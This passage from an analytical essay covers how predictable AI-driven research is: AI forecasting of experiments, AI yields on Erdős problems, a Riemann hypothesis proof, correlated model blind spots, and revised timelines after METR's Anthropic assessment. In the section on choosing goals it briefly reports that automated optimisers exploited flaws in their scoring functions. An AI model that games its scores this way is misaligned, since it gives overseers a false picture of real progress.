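Zhao and colleagues applied the same method to AI research agents, forecasting the curve of an agent's best score so far on a task. For a single agent, the forecasts were no better than repeating the last value. GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of −0.11 and Claude Opus 5 had a skill of −0.05, neither clearly different from zero. This is because an agent's best score stays flat for long stretches and then jumps when the agent finds something better, and the models often predicted jumps that never came.

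Forecasts were more useful when they drew on several agents working on the same task. Given the first 20% of all the runs on each task, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the tasks by how much improvement was still to come, with a rank correlation of 0.72. A conventional statistical method reached 0.54, though the margins of error overlap. In a test that varied the number of runs, the correlation rose from 0.42 with two runs per task to 0.63 with eight. More runs average out the differences between them, which is also why a field's yearly progress is steadier than its individual discoveries. A company could use such a ranking to decide where to assign its next hundred agents, but it would not know which agent would make the next advance, or when.

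### Leaked answers and easy comparisons

An AI model might score well on these tests because it has already read the answers. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), researchers trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that one copy also saw how certain events had turned out. The more outcomes it saw, the better it appeared to forecast them. The improvement was greatest on hard questions, so doing well on them doesn't prove that a model is forecasting.

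Leaked answers cannot explain all the good results. Kanke had every experiment run specially for the study, as did Bansal and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues trained the 72 models themselves, so there were no published results to remember. Bansal and colleagues did use old contests, however, and good published solutions to those may have helped indirectly.

Wen and colleagues required at least one idea in each test pair to be newer than GPT-4.1's training data. Their strictest test used 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas and existing methods. The system was right on 21, or 63.6%, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Its accuracy on unpublished ideas could be well below the 77% it scored on published ones.

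Easy comparisons are the more serious problem. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) sorted pairs of ideas by how far apart their benchmark scores were. A small model they trained on such pairs was right on 71% of the closest pairs and about 85% of the others. On benchmarks outside language research, it was right only 46% of the time under a strict scoring rule, where guessing would be right about 25% of the time. On the easiest pairs, nearly all the trained models did better when the newer idea won, so part of the models' success may come from assuming that newer ideas are better.

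Bansal and colleagues' figure of 82% is probably inflated for a similar reason. They asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, and a model can often identify which half a change belongs to. In real research, people try to improve the score and have usually discarded the obviously bad options before they ask for a forecast, so the remaining choices are more like the closest pairs.

Even so, AI models are skilled at forecasting process improvement, especially how a smooth training curve will continue and whether a change to a familiar method will help. There is much less evidence that they, or human experts, can tell which unfamiliar idea will work, and almost none that they can tell when such an idea will arrive. A record of similar experiments helped most in these tests, but a truly new idea has no such record. This lack may also make it hard to train good judgment about new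 ideas.

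## Whether automating research removes the unpredictability or moves it

A truly new idea gives a forecaster no similar cases to learn from, but automation might make that matter less. A factory manager can't say which light bulbs will be faulty, yet she knows roughly how many of the next ten thousand will be. A company with enough AI researchers might be able to predict its discoveries in the same way. The argument goes like this:

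1. Attempts at research problems become so cheap that a company can make a huge number of them.
2. The researcher is an AI model. The company can measure its ability beforehand, and that ability is the same on the last attempt as on the first.
3. Computers check the results quickly and reliably.
4. Discovery therefore becomes a production process with a known yield, meaning a known share of attempts that succeed.

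The premises are plausible. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that pace, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Automated researchers are also easier to count than human ones. A company knows how many copies of its model are working on each problem, whereas Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for years almost in secret.

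Adding searchers alone can make the date of a discovery much easier to predict. For one searcher with a hazard rate of 5% a year, the 80% interval for the time to discovery is 2 to 46 years. For a thousand such searchers working independently, it is 18 hours to 17 days.

### How many problems AI systems solve

Mathematics is the most favourable field for testing the argument because results are easiest to check there. Mathematicians and AI models can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If nobody can predict how much a given amount of research will discover even in mathematics, it is unlikely that anyone can in a field where checking an idea takes a three-month training run.

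A list of AI's successes isn't enough to calculate its success rate. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects 50 papers that report AI results on open problems, but nobody knows how many other problems AI systems tried and failed to solve. Some "open" problems also turn out to have known answers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of problem 397 on the website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. After an AI model solved it, people noticed that it had been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

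A study's results can be misread even when the number of attempts is known. One study of 700 Erdős problems is sometimes quoted as having 13 successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions that the AI system found in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts four open problems that the system solved on its own.

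Two other studies required proofs in Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 353 statements from Erdős problems and 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, had chosen as the most difficult and interesting of those still open. Then, in October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 problems. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

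| AI system | Problems | Solved | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia (Google DeepMind) | 700 Erdős problems listed as open | 4 | 0.6% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 statements from Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 conjectures about sequences | 44 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, before its release | 68 especially hard Erdős conjectures | 2 | 2.9% |
| Internal OpenAI model | About 4,000 open problems | 372 | 9.3% |

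The yields differ by a factor of 16, and they also depend on what counts as solved. Adamczewski and Bloom say that AlphaProof Nexus's nine statements belong to seven problems, of which it clearly resolved only four. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of its 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Full solutions therefore made up about 6% of the 4,000.

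Someone who had known the 9.3% yield in advance could have predicted the total closely. If the outcomes were independent, the 95% interval would have run from 336 to 408 solved problems. But Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, which would have meant 1,800. A past yield is useful for forecasting only if the next list of problems is like the last one.

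The attempts were cheap. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly put at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost $1,100 to $11,000 with the failures included. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 for each of their harder conjectures.

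Repeated attempts are where the comparison with a factory fails. In the main test, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each model one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of compute and 72 hours. They then let GPT-6 Astra try again, often with more money:

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Number 74 | 6 of 6 |
| Number 126 | 4 of 4 |
| Number 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Number 548 | 1 of 3 |
| Number 571 | 1 of 3 |
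| 56 others | 0 of 172 |

Fourteen of these 192 attempts (7%) succeeded. If every attempt had had the same 7% chance, the successes would have been spread over about 13 conjectures instead of five, so success depended mostly on which conjecture the model was working on. The main test solved two conjectures for about $20,000, and all the attempts together solved five for over $220,000.

Unlike a factory, which can keep making the same bulb, a model that solves problems is left with the ones it has failed to solve. If OpenAI gave the same model the roughly 3,600 problems it hadn't solved, and each attempt had an independent 9.3% chance of success, the model would solve about 337 more. It would solve far fewer if the problems behaved like the Erdős conjectures.

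A better model changes the yield again. GPT-6 Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 in all ten attempts. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, tried each conjecture once and failed all eight attempts. For these two conjectures, success seems to have gone from unlikely to nearly certain with one new model. Forecasting next year's yield therefore requires predicting the ability of models that don't exist yet.

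The argument that automating research removes the unpredictability works for the number of problems solved, as long as the model and budget stay fixed and there are enough new, similar problems. Those conditions could hold for a few months at a time.

### Forecasts of single proofs

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how prime numbers are distributed. It states that the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs that make the function equal zero) all have a real part of one half, apart from some well-understood exceptions. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes a four-page announcement and 17 million lines of Lean code.

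Forecasters had expected a much longer wait. In the year before the proof, the median forecast date on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was December 2059. Assuming a constant hazard rate, that median implies about a 2% chance of a proof in the first year. The site's median forecast for the next solution to any of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, was September 2031.

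Traders on Manifold, a prediction market, were sceptical too. In *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, they gave an 86% chance to "no proof", partly because the rules required publication in a prestigious journal. They gave better odds to AI solving any one of a large group of problems, with a 29% chance of this happening before 2027 in *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*. That forecast depended less on luck with any single conjecture, but the traders still had to guess how good the next AI models would be.

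More specific forecasts can succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. Traders on Manifold gave a 3% chance to *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, and OpenAI didn't find the first proof because Anthropic did.

The same leap in AI mathematics made nearly all of these forecasts wrong, so their failures are not independent. One early proof also can't show that the 2% forecast was badly calibrated, but it does show that easy, automatic checking had not made the date of this proof predictable.

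Forecasters were better at predicting what the answer would be. In Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, they gave the hypothesis a 92% chance of being true if anyone settled it by 2100. But *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. OpenAI's model answered it in October, with the opposite result from the one most experts expected.

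Forecasters had one good warning about six weeks before the Riemann hypothesis was proved. OpenAI's October results included a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been able to exclude only a thin sliver of the region where zeros might lie, so this result was a strong reason for forecasters to raise their hazard rates. But Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who says nobody had imagined that anyone would prove so strong a partial result without proving the whole hypothesis. A forecaster waiting for the steps that experts expected would not have known to look for this one.

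OpenAI says the partial result did not come from its standard procedure, and Alpöge worked on the full proof with Claude. The 9.3% yield is therefore weak evidence about results like these. Leech and colleagues judge at least three of the October results worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. If batches of 4,000 problems produce three such results on average, the square-root rule implies that their number would typically vary by 58% from batch to batch, compared with about 5% for the total number solved.

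Important results can also come in clusters. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems. Clustering makes the yearly total of important results less steady than the square-root rule implies.

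The TEA LEAVES tests showed the same contrast in AI research, with useful forecasts for groups of agents but not for single ones.

### Choosing the goal and the measure

A computer can check a proof, but somebody has to decide what is worth proving. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark covers solving problems but not finding them, and that finding them is the harder part of much mathematical research. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces understanding, not theorems as such. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs, so by Thurston's standard the release had not yet produced much.

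AI researchers usually measure success with a score. A company can automate the search for changes that raise the score, but those changes may not make the model more useful, which is what the company wants. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an essay on automating research, argues that which measure improved matters more than whether one did. Researchers can accidentally train on the test questions, or choose a benchmark that favours their method. One commenter on the essay, who had built several automated optimisers, found that nearly all of them ended up exploiting flaws in their scoring function, and that it took about a month to correct optimisers that had looked finished after a day.

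A simple model shows why more attempts don't solve this problem. Suppose a company tests many changes and keeps the one with the highest score, and suppose the scores and real values both follow bell curves, with correlation v. The expected real value of the chosen change is then v times the expected highest score, with both measured in standard deviations.

| Changes tested | Expected highest score | Real value if v = 0.3 | Real value if v = 0.6 |
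|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

Doubling v, the correlation between score and value, helps more than testing a hundred times as many changes. It also matters more for forecasting. With 10,000 tests, the company can predict the highest score quite precisely. But if it doesn't know whether v is 0.3 or 0.6, its forecast of the real gain is uncertain by a factor of two, however many changes it tests.

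ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, builds this into a forecast of AI progress. The model, posted in November 2026, has three steps:

1. AI systems run small experiments, and their judgement determines how good the experiments are.
2. The company tries the best small result at full scale. "Transfer" is the share of the measured gain that survives.
3. The gain at full scale produces real value. "Validity" is how well the measured gain reflects what the company ultimately wants, such as a better model.

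Judging transfer is fairly easy to learn, because each large run shows whether the small experiment was a good guide. Judging validity is harder, because people have to notice when a system has gamed a score and see how a model performs in real use. ronbodkin therefore assumes that for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI's judgement improves by 3 standard deviations on transfer but only 0.5 on validity.

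With those assumptions, AI outperforms top human experts in February 2029, 27 months after ronbodkin published the model. If judgement of validity also improves by 3 standard deviations a year, this happens in June 2027, only 7 months after publication. The wait is almost four times as long without that one change, and nobody has measured how fast judgement of validity improves.

The closest measurements are of related skills. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 AI models eight research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. A model has twice the experimental taste of an expert if it reaches the same score with half the experiment compute. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 2.3 times the taste of the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This skill is closer to transfer than to validity,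 because the problem and the scoring measure were both given.

The same experiments also show that a forecast can depend heavily on which measure it extrapolates. The models' taste, measured by compute saved, has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, but their performance measured by final score has doubled only about every 15 months, with no recent acceleration.

AI models do worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Another human researcher would agree with them an estimated 77% of the time. This supports the idea that judgement about goals lags behind judgement about experiments, but it can't confirm ronbodkin's figure of 0.5, because it measures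 how skilled models are, not how fast they improve. It also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would turn out well.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. Research taste may be improving more slowly than average, but probably still fast, partly because skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. *AI Safety Isn’t So Unique* suggests that companies could use checkable tasks to train habits such as questioning assumptions and considering other approaches, and hope they generalise. Companies have a strong incentive to try, since many commercial tasks are also hard to check.

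Todd and ronbodkin disagree less than it seems, since ronbodkin's slower case ends only 20 months after the faster one, which roughly matches a lag of a couple of years. If they are right, uncertainty about goals will matter most during the limited period when AI systems can run experiments well but can't yet judge which results are valuable.

The problem could last longer if even people can't tell for years whether a result was valuable. The computer scientist Narayanan argues that productivity gains are obvious at once, while true progress becomes clear only in retrospect. Better judgement can't fully replace evidence that doesn't exist yet. The problem is smallest where the score is what people want, as when an engineer makes a training run cheaper without changing its result.

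### Copies with the same blind spots

The square-root rule also breaks down if a thousand copies of one model, with the same training and often the same tools, fail together. If ρ is the correlation between any two attempts, the average result of n attempts varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Correlation between attempts | 1,000 attempts are equivalent to |
|---|---|
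| 0 | 1,000 independent attempts |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success. A thousand independent attempts bring 100 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 9. If the outcomes of any two attempts have a correlation of 0.1, the average is still 100 but the standard deviation is 95. Making a million attempts would barely reduce the spread relative to the average, because it can't fall below the relative spread of 10 independent attempts (1 divided by the correlation).

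The reason for the correlation also matters to a company that needs only one success. Suppose there is a 53% chance that the model is capable of solving a problem, in which case each copy has a 19% chance of solving it. Otherwise no copy can. The average chance is again 10% and the correlation 0.1. There is a 47% chance that every attempt will fail, whether the company makes a thousand attempts or a million.

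The Erdős conjectures look like an extreme case of this. The correlation between two attempts by GPT-6 Astra at the same conjecture was roughly 0.8, if we treat the attempts as comparable even though their budgets differed. But much of that correlation must come from some conjectures being harder for any researcher, not from blind spots peculiar to one model.

*h1* (2026) contains a clearer example of a shared blind spot. The theorem-proving system it describes made 16 attempts at Erdős problem 125. All 16 ended with the same kind of error, a timeout in the software that runs Lean, so they were closer to one experiment than to 16 independent ones. AlphaProof Nexus had already solved the problem, so it was not out of reach for AI.

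When every copy of the software shares a fault, one repair fixes them all, and many results may then arrive at once. Progress would come in bursts whose timing depends on when people find the faults. The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss may have happened in a similar way, if one obstacle really had been holding back two years of improvements.

A company can reduce the correlation by using different models. In the example with a 47% chance of total failure, adding a second model whose blind spots were unrelated to the first's would cut that chance to 22%. Adding a million more copies of the first model would not change it. Real models' blind spots may be less independent than this example assumes. On the hard Erdős conjectures, the four other models solved nothing that GPT-6 Astra had missed. Narayanan expects ideas to become more alike as researchers everywhere use the same or similar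 models, which would also raise the correlation between companies.

Copies of a model don't always reach a result the same way, however. Adamczewski and Bloom compared the 12 solutions to the three conjectures that GPT-6 Astra solved more than once and, at first look, found seven distinct arguments, including three different ways to disprove conjecture 74. Human researchers also share textbooks, fashions and mistakes, so the fair comparison is with them rather than with perfectly independent searchers. Automation makes total progress less predictable only if it replaces a varied group of people with a less varied group of models, and it makes progress more predictable if companies use different models, give them different starting points and check for faults the models share.

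### How feedback enlarges errors

When AI does the research that improves AI, a small error in the estimated returns to research can cause a large error in the forecast dates. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that yearly effort is proportional to output A, and the first doubling of A takes six months. Under the earlier formula A = I^r, each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

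For comparison, suppose instead that research effort doubles every six months regardless of what happens to A. Output then doubles every 6/r months.

| Returns to research (r) | Ten doublings, with feedback | Ten doublings, with effort growing at a fixed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 148 months | 75 months |
| 1 | 60 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 38 months | 50 months |
| 2 | 20 months | 30 months |

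If a forecaster knows only that r is between 0.8 and 2, her latest date without feedback is 2.5 times as far away as her earliest. With feedback, it is more than 7 times as far away. Davidson and Houlden's range for r is much wider, from 0.4 to 3.6. With feedback, ten doublings would take 15 months at the top of that range and about 9,000 years at the bottom. Genewein and colleagues warn that under exponential or hyperbolic growth "uncertainty margins rapidly explode", so a median forecast may not be much use for making decisions.

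Nobody would keep the number of chips fixed for 9,000 years. Adding chips increases research effort even if the software doesn't improve, which helps most when returns are low. If the company doubles its chips every year, and the first doubling of output still takes six months, ten doublings take 15 months at r = 2 and 42 months at r = 0.8. The wait at r = 0.8 is then only 2.8 times as long, close to the ratio without feedback.

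Fixed delays narrow the range from the other end, by lengthening the shortest time. If training runs make every doubling take at least three months, then with a fixed number of chips, ten doublings at r = 2 take 34 months instead of 20. At r = 0.8, ten doublings still take 148 months, because each one already took longer than three months. The ratio between the slower and faster times falls from more than 7 to about 4.

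A forecaster can also revise her estimate of r as research proceeds. The second doubling takes about four months if r is 2 and seven if r is 0.8, so with good measurements she could soon tell which value is closer. But if r is 2, the first three doublings take 13 months and the other seven take less than 7 months in total. By the time she is confident that r is high, most of the improvement may be only months away.

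Feedback therefore enlarges forecast errors most when AI does nearly all the research, the supply of chips is roughly fixed, and no step has to take a long time. As long as people still do much of the work and companies keep buying chips at a steady rate, the errors should be closer to those in the right-hand column.

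## Forecasts of AI research automation and their record

A small error in the estimated returns to research can move a forecast date by years, so it matters how accurate past forecasts have been. No company has fully automated AI research, so the main forecasts remain unresolved. But people have also forecast intermediate steps, such as the length of tasks AI can do and how much it speeds up research. By November 2026, some of these forecasts could be compared with measurements.

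### What forecasters expected

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a small 2025 pilot study in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 8 experts in AI or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. Participants estimated the probability that, before 2029, AI would advance as much in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024, measured in effective compute. That would be three times the earlier pace.

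Participants also said what they would think if certain things happened first:

| What happens first | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specified | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some remain much more sceptical |

If AI succeeded at month-long projects, the two groups' forecasts would become close, mostly because the superforecasters would change theirs. The experts' median would hardly change, which is odd. They may have expected such success anyway, or thought it wasn't enough. With only eight people, a median can also hide large individual changes. Both groups expected to learn little from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected it by 2027.

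The forecasts contain little detail on how automation would come about. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a gradual path on which AI first speeds up coding, then handles parts of a research project, and finally runs whole research cycles. In terms of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, most of the group expected small steps up to automation but disagreed about whether a leap would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at AI companies. The team had invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, so the results can't be used to estimate how common each view is in the field.

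### How forecasts of AI capability turned out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied just under 20 hours, but she chose a median of 24 because growth might have sped up. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40.

In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too low, and guessed that the true horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours.

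The January forecast has held up better than the correction. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, but it used new, harder tasks. A 27-hour horizon in November and that doubling time imply a horizon of about 5 hours nine months earlier, not the 12 hours estimated in February. Either the new tasks are harder than their human completion times suggest or the February estimate was too high, which is quite possible, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler found that changing the formula to account for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%, which would put the 27-hour horizon at about 35 to 40 hours.

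Most other forecasts of AI capability were too low. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both groups were more pessimistic than Yudkowsky, and the superforecasters much more so than Christiano had to be for his side of their bet. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked many newer forecasts, including his own:

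| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
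| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts were higher than most. He concludes that superforecasters underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on growth and employment so far.

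OpenAI's forecast of its own progress also did well. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and OpenAI says its measurements show that it met the goal on time. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it looks, because the company could direct staff and chips towards the goal and judged for itself whether it had succeeded.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario for automated research. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised that figure to 75%. AI's contribution to research was also behind the scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

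### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Nine months later, the same group thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. They changed their minds because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague checked that person's work.

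The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and the ratio for models from all developers was 1.4. METR's overall judgement was a factor of about 2 on well-specified tasks.

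METR mentions two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals did, in which case the 1.9 could be right for Anthropic.

Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz notes that someone with only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The internal models make that argument hard to maintain. However, the forum user dprkay redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data quite well. The two descriptions lead to different forecasts, because a one-off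 jump doesn't repeat every year.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI currently accounts for perhaps 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck holding progress back.

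Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of progress in methods and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The removed evidence might therefore strengthen the conclusion, but other people might also interpret some of it differently.

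### How large the miss was

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published probabilities for how much AI would be speeding up progress by November. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more. Lifland and colleagues later inferred a speed-up of 1.7 from METR's report. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

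Taking 80% of a twofold acceleration on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.7. The same calculation with METR's other figures shows how much the size of the miss depends on the measurement. The last column uses a share of 50%, because Tadepalli expects experiment compute to explain roughly as much of the acceleration as AI's help does.

| Acceleration | AI's contribution if it caused 80% | AI's contribution if it caused 50% |
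|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's analyses) | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2.9 (highest) | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Greenblatt's forecast was about right if the figure for all developers is the better guide. But if the main estimate is right and AI caused most of the acceleration, nearly everyone's published forecast was too low.

The pilot study's question used an earlier reference period, 2018 to 2024. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, and METR's factor of 1.4 for all developers would come on top of that. The current pace would then be about 2.7 times the pace before April 2024, close to the threefold speed-up in the question. However, it would still have to last for two years, and a rise in index points is not the same as growth in effective compute. The superforecasters' 8% looks low now, but the question stays open until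 2029.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's report by forecasting again when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They tried six methods:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
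| Extend Anthropic employees' own reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated, and how far | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson of software that improves itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Project's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

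The first method assumes that automation brings no further acceleration. It gives two dates because the calculation was done both with and without uncertainty about the inputs. The fourth gives December if employees' reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI contributed almost nothing a year earlier and the whole speed-up has happened since. Davidson's model gives superintelligence within about a year, but only if software progress can keep accelerating without more chips, and Davidson says he is less confident of that than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

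The last method simulates many possible histories, each with its own values for quantities such as the returns to research. Lifland and colleagues keep only the histories in which AI is multiplying the pace by about 1.7 in November 2026. Half of these reach a superhuman researcher by February 2027. That date moves later if the histories must also show a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, because most of those that reach 1.7 in November get there by growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

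All the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down by a substantial amount. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds that it would come before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Most of the six methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about its own work, so an error in either would shift several dates at once. The methods mostly agree, which would be strong evidence only if they were independent.

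The filter in the last method is also too strict, because it treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is multiplying the pace by either 1.2 or 1.7, and gives the second a 4% chance before reading METR's report. If METR was six times as likely to write such a report in the second case, her 4% should rise to 20%. It would have to be 24 times as likely for her to reach even odds. But a surprise this large is also a reason to doubt the model that produced the 4%, and its probabilities. Both are reasons for a wider range of dates than either the August forecast or the filtered one.

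### Reasons to expect later dates

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). One reason is that employees probably overstate how much AI helps them. Anthropic's figure of 12 comes from informal polls in which staff clicked on an emoji to show how much faster they were working. Tadepalli calculates that if the uplift were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models.

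OpenAI asked its researchers about trade-offs of this kind. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep using the best models instead of the older GPT-5.2. If useful labour rises with the square root of headcount, losing 40% of the staff cuts it to 77%, so the newer models give an uplift of about 1.3. Asking about trade-offs is much better than asking people for a multiple, but this uplift is relative to GPT-5.2, which was itself useful. The uplift over working without AI must be larger, so Tadepalli's comparison of 1.3 with 7 exaggerates the gap.

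He also argues that Google DeepMind has caught up in public models, which would be hard to explain if better internal models had been giving Anthropic and OpenAI a growing advantage. He concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on models it hasn't released.

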